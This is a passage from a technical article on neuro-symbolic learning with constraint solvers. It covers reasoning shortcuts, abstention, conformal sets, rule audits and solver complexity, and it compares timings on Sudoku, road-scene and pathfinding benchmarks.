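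When Chang and colleagues scored only the blank cells, the digit reader never did better than chance and SATNet solved 0% of the boards. The same change made no difference on typed puzzles, where SATNet still solved 97.6%. So SATNet could learn the rules but not which image stood for which digit. Even when the given cells were scored too, which leaked their labels, 8 of 10 training runs failed completely. Where digit labels are available, Chang and colleagues recommend using them to train the digit reader first.

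SATNet's failure showed in its accuracy. A reasoning shortcut is harder to notice because the network obeys the rules and gives the right final answers while using the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Its network is trained only on whether the car should stop. If the network detects a "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, the car still stops every time it should. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrians are on the street, the car drives on even when there is a pedestrian, because the network has labeled the pedestrian as a red light.

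*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a simpler shortcut, in which a network reads every handwritten 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 yet fits its training data perfectly. This can happen if, for example, the labels show only whether two digits are equal. A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never predicting the "if" part. For example, a network that never labels anything as crossing can't break the rule that anything crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) warns that this is a particular problem when the rules provide most of the training signal.

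Training with faulty rules can even reward a network for misreading its input. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) describes an example from a test on family relationships. A network trained together with an imperfect reasoning program invented the fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the program then reached the right answer. When Google's Gemini identified the relationships correctly, the program's limitations led to the wrong answer.

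A solver can check for shortcuts before anyone trains a network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines whether the rules allow only one way to match inputs to symbols. Suppose four unfamiliar signs, A, B, C and D, stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the data show only that A + B = 1 and C + D = 5. Each pair can swap its values independently, so four matchings fit. Adding A + C = 2 leaves only one. To check for uniqueness, a solver can find one matching, add a clause that forbids it, and search again. If the clauses are unsatisfiable, the first matching was the only one.

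Even when only one matching fits the rules, training may not find it. In another of Gao and Jiang's experiments, only the true labels fitted all the counts. When the ambiguous counts made up 98% of the loss, 25 of 96 runs reversed every label. When they made up 90%, all the runs found the true labels. The reversed labels broke some of the rules, so a check would have exposed them.

A few labelled examples can help a model recognise concepts much better. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) used one labelled example of each concept and raised the F1 score for concept recognition from 4% to 96% on a handwritten-digit task and from 25% to 94% on a logic task with images. These are only two benchmark tasks, and Marconato and colleagues still consider it an open problem to prevent shortcuts in general without a lot of labelling.

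### Confident mistakes before the search begins

Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, traced the failures of a Sudoku system to its first step. The system pairs a neural network with an exact checker instead of a SAT solver. It starts with every digit possible in each blank cell, and the network deletes the digits it scores as very unlikely. A search then tries the remaining digits, and the system returns a grid only if the checker accepts it.

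On 180 new 6×6 puzzles with 14 given digits, the system solved 137 and failed on 43. In all 43 failures, and in none of the successes, the network's first pass had deleted a digit that the solution needed. The system can't restore a deleted digit, so no search could solve those puzzles. A better search reduced the number of wrong grids from 74,864 to 50 but solved the same puzzles. Requiring stronger evidence for each deletion didn't help either, because the network scored the needed digits below 0.02.

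The fix uses a symmetry of Sudoku. Relabelling the digits throughout a puzzle, for example by swapping the 1s and 5s, doesn't change its logic. Komissarov ran the network on four relabelled versions of each puzzle and kept any digit that survived in at least one of them. The system then solved all 180 puzzles. This worked because the network's mistakes depended on the particular digits, so it rarely made the same mistake on different versions. Inputs without such a symmetry need another source of varied predictions.

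A search over only the network's highest-ranked digits has a similar limit. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) tested a network that solved 531 of 1,000 puzzles. All 469 of its wrong grids broke a rule. Searching its top two or three digits for each blank changed the number solved only slightly, but searching the top four raised it to 754. The researchers chose the cutoff of four using the same puzzles, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

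Weighted MaxSAT avoids permanent deletions. If the network gives a needed digit a probability of 1%, choosing that digit carries a high penalty but remains possible. Error flags don't give this protection unless the system has a fallback for missed flags.

### Declining to answer

The system that Komissarov studied never returned an invalid grid, because it gave no answer when the checker rejected every attempt. This is a strong guarantee for a puzzle with one solution, but a system can meet it while answering almost no puzzles. On 9×9 puzzles with 25 given digits, three versions trained without relabelled digits answered one puzzle out of 540 between them. Training on relabelled digits raised the average to 96.5%.

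When many outputs are valid, a checker can't identify the right one, so the system needs another signal that an output may be wrong. The network's confidence is a weak signal. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* explains that networks that treat labels as independent can become overconfident in a shortcut, which is a way to satisfy the rules with the wrong labels. A network's internal activations may be more useful. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) tested a language model on 190 small Sudokus and found that its internal states indicated errors more reliably than its confidence did.

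A system can also use conformal prediction to return a set of answers with a known error rate. This method needs labelled examples that the network didn't train on. Each example gets a score, typically 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true answer. With 99 examples and a target error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. For a new input, the system returns every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. On average, at least 95% of these sets contain the true answer, provided that the new inputs resemble the labelled examples.

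*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* adds rules to this method. To add two handwritten digits, the method builds one set of possible digit pairs and another of possible sums. It then removes every sum that no pair produces and every pair whose sum is not in the other set. If each original set omits the correct value at most 5% of the time and the rules are correct, both reduced sets contain the correct values at least 90% of the time. The guarantee weakens as the rules become less reliable, and a set with many answers may be of little use.

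### Reporting what the solver changed

A corrected prediction can come with a list of the labels that the solver changed and their total penalty. In the pedestrian example, someone who reviewed the corrections with the largest penalties would soon notice that one rule kept moving pedestrians off the road. Basciano and colleagues generate reports that give the broken relation, the suspected field and a proposed value for an engineer to check.

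A report of the solver's changes can't show errors that break no rule, like those in the 613 altered aircraft records, so a report of no changes is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

### Testing the rules on new data

Rules that hold on the data they were derived from can fail on other data. In the aircraft study, one set of limits was derived from 44 training aircraft, with a margin of 12% at each end. All 44 satisfied the limits by construction, but 38 of the 63 other aircraft broke at least one, although nobody had altered their records. A solver that enforced these limits would have changed most of the new records unnecessarily.

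Giunchiglia and colleagues selected their rules using the whole dataset, which left no labelled boxes for an independent test. A better audit would set aside entire videos, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. It would count how often the true labels break each rule, and a person would inspect every violation.

Even if none of n independent examples breaks a rule, the rule's true exception rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 examples, that is 0.3%. An audit also won't reveal a missing rule unless someone looks for wrong predictions that passed every check.

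### What a solver's proof certifies

Some solvers write a proof of their answer that a separate program can check. This protects against bugs in the solver, but it proves only that the answer follows from the clauses and weights the solver received. If a digit reader mistakes a 7 for a 1, a valid proof may show that the returned grid is the only solution to the wrong puzzle.

Proofs that no solution exists have the same limit. The unsatisfiable cores in Sarkar's repair loop prove that the listed rules conflict, but they don't identify which of them is wrong.

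The premises need their own check. In *CPUNeSy* (2026), a language model turns a text into facts and rules, and a checker tests whether the text supports each one before the system reasons with it. This can catch a rule that the model invented, but not a mistake in the text itself.

Engineers can also try to prove properties of a whole network, such as that a car always stops for a pedestrian on the road. Marconato and colleagues point out that such a proof depends on what the network has learned to label as a pedestrian. If the network labels some pedestrians as red lights, the proof can be valid without covering those people.

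## When is the solver too slow?

The solver is too slow if its correction arrives too late to be useful. The road-scene solver took about a millisecond, while the original abductive learning search for wrong Sudoku cells hadn't finished after an hour. The delay depends on what the solver has to work out, how the rules overlap and how often the system calls it.

### Checking, finding and counting

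Checking an output is fast. The 243 road-scene rules contain 2.86 labels each on average, so a program can check a prediction by looking up about 700 values.

Finding a valid output can be much harder than checking one, because the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method always finds one in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. On the worst inputs, known methods take exponential time, so each extra label can multiply the running time.

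A corrected output must be valid and close to the raw prediction. Giunchiglia and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a valid output exists within a given number of changes, or within a given total weight of changes. This is at least as hard as finding any valid output, because with 41 labels and a limit of 41 changes, every valid output is close enough. The difficulty comes from large limits. A program can test every output within two changes of the raw prediction in 862 checks, but for 20 changes it would need about 1.1 trillion.

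A third task is to add up the probabilities of all the valid outputs, which came to 0.327 in the traffic-light example. Training a network with the rules enforced also requires this total. Computing it is #P-hard ("sharp-P-hard"), meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding one, since a count above zero shows that a solution exists.

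In *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques*, Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) identify which kinds of rules make these tasks manageable. When every rule places one category inside another, such as "every dog is an animal", and a category can belong to several broader ones, the closest valid output is easy to find. The problem is equivalent to splitting a network in two by removing the links with the smallest total weight. Adding up the probabilities is still #P-hard. The same is true for rules about pairing, such as "no worker has two tasks and no task has two workers". With either kind of rule, correction at inference can handle thousands of labels, but training with the rules enforced can't, unless it uses an approximation.

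A small change to the rules can make the problem harder or easier. If a hierarchy also has arbitrary rules that two categories exclude each other, even the closest valid output becomes hard to find. But if the hierarchy is a tree, and two categories exclude each other unless one contains the other, then n categories have only n + 1 valid outputs. These are the empty output and, for each category, that category together with all the broader ones that contain it. The iNaturalist collection of nature photographs has 5,089 species, and a program could score every valid output in a tree of that size without a solver.

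### Why the worst case may be rare

NP-completeness is about the hardest inputs, but real rules often produce easier ones. Most of the road-scene rules only forbid two labels from occurring together, and each label appears in about 17 rules on average. So once the solver sets one label to true, unit propagation determines the values of many others.

Problems are also easier when each rule involves only a few neighbouring labels. Suppose 1,000 labels stand in a row and each rule connects two neighbours. A program can go along the row and, at each label, keep only the lowest penalty so far if that label is true and the lowest if it is false. It can work out each pair of numbers from the previous pair, so it needs only a few thousand steps, even though there are 2^1000 combinations of labels.

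Treewidth is roughly the number of labels such a program must track at once. With k labels and treewidth w, the running time is proportional to k × 2^w. For 1,000 labels, that is about a million steps at treewidth 10 and about 10^15 at treewidth 40. The running time therefore depends much more on how the rules connect the labels than on how many labels there are.

Many useful rules are not local in this sense. Each Sudoku cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, and these groups overlap across the whole grid. Ledaguenel and colleagues note that most kinds of rules in this field don't have a limited treewidth. A low treewidth makes a problem manageable, but some problems without it, such as the category hierarchies, are manageable too.

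Speed also depends on how the problem is formulated. In *A-NESI*, van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) studied networks that learn to add handwritten numbers. DeepProbLog, which computes the probabilities exactly, took about 100 times longer with each increase in the length of the numbers. For two 15-digit numbers, an exact method with this formulation would have to go through about 10^15 options per question. According to Ledaguenel and colleagues, later researchers found another formulation in which the time for exact computation grows only in proportion to the number of digits. Column addition suggests why this is possible, since only the carry passes from one column to the next.

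### What the measured times include

The table gives the time for one input.

| Task | Method | Time per input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road scenes, 41 labels and 243 rules | MaxHS | about 1 ms at most | Giunchiglia and colleagues |
| Typed Sudoku | MiniSAT alone | 0.23 ms | Hu and colleagues |
| Typed Sudoku | Error flags, then MiniSAT | 0.22 ms | Hu and colleagues |
| Typed Sudoku | Prolog alone | 106 ms | Hu and colleagues |
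| Typed Sudoku | Error flags, then Prolog | 32 ms | Hu and colleagues |
| Cooling control, 7 rules | Differentiable layer, exact form | 28.6 ms | *DisjunctiveNet* |
| Cooling control, 7 rules | Differentiable layer, cheaper form | 25.0 ms | *DisjunctiveNet* |

These figures come from different machines and programs, so only large differences mean much. The cooling task also has rules about quantities, such as fan speed, which a plain SAT solver doesn't handle.

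Hu and colleagues timed the network and solver together on 1,000 Sudoku boards, and the table divides their totals by 1,000 to give an average per board. They don't state whether the totals include loading the rules. A Sudoku needs thousands of clauses, and reloading them for every board could take longer than solving the board. An engineer can avoid this by loading the rules once and giving the solver each board's digits as temporary assumptions.

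An average can also hide a slow case. MiniSAT's total of 0.227 seconds would be the same if one board took 100 milliseconds and the other 999 took 0.127 milliseconds each. For a car or a factory controller, the longest time matters, so the upper limit reported for the road scenes is more useful than an average.

The road-scene time is for one box, and a frame can contain many. At a millisecond each, correcting 20 boxes one after another would take up to 20 milliseconds. But no rule connects labels in different boxes, so several processor cores could correct them at the same time.

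### A fast solver leaves little to save

With error flags, raising C makes the network keep more cells and leaves the solver less work. The table shows accuracy and total time for Hu and colleagues' 1,000 typed boards.

| Setting | Boards solved | Time with MiniSAT | Time with Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 100% | 0.227 s | 105.8 s |
| Flags, C = 0.7 | 99.1% | 0.239 s | 68.6 s |
| Flags, C = 0.8 | 97.4% | 0.217 s | 31.9 s |
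| Flags, C = 0.9 | 96.6% | 0.206 s | 20.5 s |

With MiniSAT, the flags save almost no time. At C = 0.8 they cut the solver's time by 0.031 seconds, but running the network takes 0.021 seconds. The net saving of 0.010 seconds is smaller than the variation between runs (about 0.02 seconds). At C = 0.7, the combined system is slower than MiniSAT alone and makes more mistakes.

With Prolog, the network's running time is negligible, and the flags save between 35% and 81% of the total running time. Lowering C from 0.9 to 0.7 more than triples the time and raises accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. But MiniSAT alone is about 90 times faster than the fastest Prolog version, so if a solver is slow, it makes sense to look for a faster one before training a network to place flags. Flags make more sense when no faster solver can handle the rules.

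On handwritten boards, the methods for choosing which cells to blank differ little in speed. For 1,000 boards, ABL-Refl took 0.22 seconds, confidence flags took 0.24 and NASR took 0.26, so the choice between them should depend on accuracy.

The exception is the original abductive learning search. Hu and colleagues estimate that it needs a billion queries per board, which would take over two days at 0.2 milliseconds each. They also estimate several hours for all 1,000 boards, which would require tens of millions of queries per second. These estimates are inconsistent, and the experiment shows only that the search takes more than an hour. Either way, making fewer queries would help much more than a faster solver.

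Checking the raw prediction first, and calling the solver only if it is invalid, also saves calls. This would avoid the solver call for more than half of the typed Sudoku boards, but for less than a tenth of the road-scene predictions.

### Compiling the rules in advance

When the rules are the same for every input, an engineer can do much of the work once, before the system is in use. Knowledge compilation turns the rules into a circuit, a diagram of "and" and "or" steps that a program can run through in a single pass. The three rules of the traffic-light example become:

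- either "traffic light" is false, and red and green are both false;
- or "traffic light" is true, and either red is true and green is false, or red is false and green can have either value.

The program finds the closest valid output by adding penalties at each "and" and taking the smallest at each "or". The network's raw prediction was "red, green, not a traffic light", with penalties of 0.847 for dropping red, 0.405 for dropping green and 0.201 for adding "traffic light". The first branch drops both colors, for a total penalty of 0.847 + 0.405, or about 1.25. The second adds "traffic light" and drops green, the color with the smaller penalty, for a total of 0.201 + 0.405, or 0.606. The program picks the second branch and returns a red traffic light, as the MaxSAT solver did.

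The same circuit gives the total probability of the valid outputs if the program multiplies at each "and" and adds at each "or". The first branch gives 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.066. The second gives 0.45 × (0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30) = 0.261. The total probability is 0.327.

Two properties make this work. The parts joined by an "and" have no labels in common, so the program can handle them separately. The options joined by an "or" can't both hold, so the program never counts an output twice. Finding the closest output needs only the first property, while adding up probabilities needs both.

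A pass through a circuit takes time proportional to the circuit's size, and the time is predictable because every input goes through the same steps. Graphics processors can also run many passes at once. But the circuit can be enormous. Rules with a low treewidth compile into small circuits, but others don't. For rules that pair up neighbouring points on a square grid, Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit grows exponentially with the width of the grid, although a well-known algorithm finds the best pairing quickly. They add that a solver can be faster than a circuit in practice, because it can use the probabilities of a particular input to shorten its search.

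Some researchers change the rules to keep the circuit small. One group wanted a network to find the lowest-weight path across 12 × 12 maps from the game Warcraft. Paths that never visit the same point twice are hard to handle in general, so the group allowed only paths of up to 29 steps, the longest in their training data. Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that a correct path in the test data could be longer, and that the system could then never return it. In a comparison by van Krieken and colleagues, the method ran out of time on 30 × 30 maps.

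### Keeping the solver out of training

A solver that is fast enough at inference time can still be too slow for training, which goes through the same examples many times. Solving each of 20,000 boards once in each of 100 passes takes two million calls. That is about eight minutes at MiniSAT's average speed, but 59 hours at Prolog's. Calls may also be slower than usual early in training, because a half-trained network produces confused problems that exact solvers struggle with, as Defresne and colleagues point out.

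Correcting outputs after training avoids this slowdown, since the solver runs only when the system is in use. Defresne and colleagues also avoid it while learning the rules. For each cell in a solved grid, their method measures how much probability the learned rules give to the right digit, given the digits in the other 80 cells. This needs only a few sums per cell instead of a search.

The plain version of this method failed completely on the test grids. In a solved grid, the other eight digits in a row determine the missing one, so a network that has learned the row rule gets no further signal to learn the column and box rules. The researchers solved this by ignoring ten randomly chosen cells each time. When one of those cells is in the same row as the missing digit, the row no longer determines that digit, and the network also has to learn from the column and box.

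With this change, the method reached perfect accuracy on hard boards after about three and a half minutes of training on 100 grids. An earlier method that called an exact solver during training was just as accurate but took more than 50 hours to train on 1,000 grids, over 80 times as long per grid. The earlier network was also about eight times larger, so the solver may not explain the whole difference.

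### When time runs out

A system with a deadline needs a time limit for the solver and a plan for when the solver reaches it. While they run, some MaxSAT solvers can report the penalty of the best valid output so far and a lower bound on the penalty of any valid output. In the traffic-light example, with weights multiplied by a thousand, a solver might start from "none of the three labels", which has a penalty of 1,252. The first unsatisfiable core shows that every valid output has a penalty of at least 405. If time ran out then, the system could return "none of the three labels" and report that the lowest possible penalty is between 405 and 1,252. With more time, both numbers reach 606, which proves that no valid output has a lower penalty than the one the solver found.

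The system can use the gap between the two numbers to judge how much to trust an unfinished answer. If the gap is small, more time would lower the penalty only slightly. If it is large, the system might treat the answer as provisional and slow the car down.

If the solver hasn't found a valid output by the deadline, the system can return the raw prediction with a warning or decline to answer. If the rules never change, an engineer can also store a valid output in advance, but it would be unrelated to the image. In a car, a warning that the labels are unreliable is safer than a valid output that describes something that isn't there.

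Konathala and colleagues' layer avoids the deadline problem because it doesn't search, though it sometimes misses the closest output.

### Approximations that can break the rules

Some other shortcuts can return an output that breaks the rules. The layer in *DisjunctiveNet* handles rules that offer several options, such as "at most 3 or at least 7". The network can be trained through this layer, which has an exact form and one that needs less computation.

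Suppose a network proposes 4.4 for a setting between 0 and 10. One rule requires the setting to be at most 3 or at least 7, and another requires it to be at most 2 or at least 5. The exact form combines the options of both rules, which leaves only "at most 2" and "at least 7". The layer returns 2 because 2 is nearer to 4.4 than 7 is.

The faster form treats each rule separately and draws a straight line across its forbidden gap. The line's height at each end of the gap is that setting's distance from 4.4. The first rule's line runs from 1.4 at 3 to 2.6 at 7, and the second rule's line runs from 2.4 at 2 to 0.6 at 5. The layer then finds the lowest point that is not below either line, which is where the lines cross, at about 3.44. This corrected setting lies in both forbidden gaps, so it breaks both rules.

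The exact form avoids this error but can become very large, because it lists every combination of options. Ten rules with two options each have 1,024 combinations, and 20 rules have more than a million. In practice, many combinations are impossible and few rules apply at once. With seven rules, the exact form took only about 14% longer than the faster one. An engineer can also combine only some of the rules. On the cooling task, combining a few came close to the exact form's compliance, though nobody knows the best way to choose which ones.

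The exact form's guarantee also requires the solver inside the layer to return a corner of the set of possible answers, because a point between two corners can break a rule. The guarantee further requires that the rules that apply to an input don't contradict one another. When they do, the layer in the cell-type experiment returns the network's output unchanged.

Another approach trains a second network to imitate the slow calculation. This can finish on larger problems but may not solve them accurately. Van Krieken and colleagues used it to decide whether a grid of handwritten digits is a valid Sudoku. The exact method was 86.7% accurate on 4 × 4 grids but ran out of time on 9 × 9 grids. Their approximation trained on the larger grids in 38 minutes, but it was only about 62% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. On the Warcraft maps, its accuracy fell from 94.6% on 12 × 12 grids to 17.1%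 on 30 × 30 grids.

The second network alone doesn't guarantee valid outputs, so van Krieken and colleagues add a symbolic program that removes any value that can't lead to a valid answer. If two digits must add up to 13, for example, the program rules out 0 to 3 for the first digit, because the second can't be more than 9. Removing these values did not lower accuracy on the addition task. With rules as complex as Sudoku's, however, deciding whether a partial answer can still lead to a valid one can be as hard as the original problem.

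Some applications have few hard rules, and only the quality of the answer matters. Defresne and colleagues applied their method to protein design, which resembles a Sudoku with up to 500 cells and 20 possible values for each. The network learns which neighbouring amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, go well together, and a solver looks for the best sequence. The search was so hard that they used a solver based on a convex approximation, which replaces the original problem with a smoother one. In the median case, the designed sequence matched the natural protein at 48.4% of positions. A perfect match isn't the goal, since many sequences fold into the same shape.

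When the rules are hard constraints, a system can run a fast approximation on every input, check each result against the rules, and call an exact solver only for the failures. If each solver call takes 100 milliseconds and 5% of the results fail, the solver adds an average of 5 milliseconds per input. Each failure still takes the full 100 milliseconds, so a system with a deadline needs a time limit on these solver calls too.
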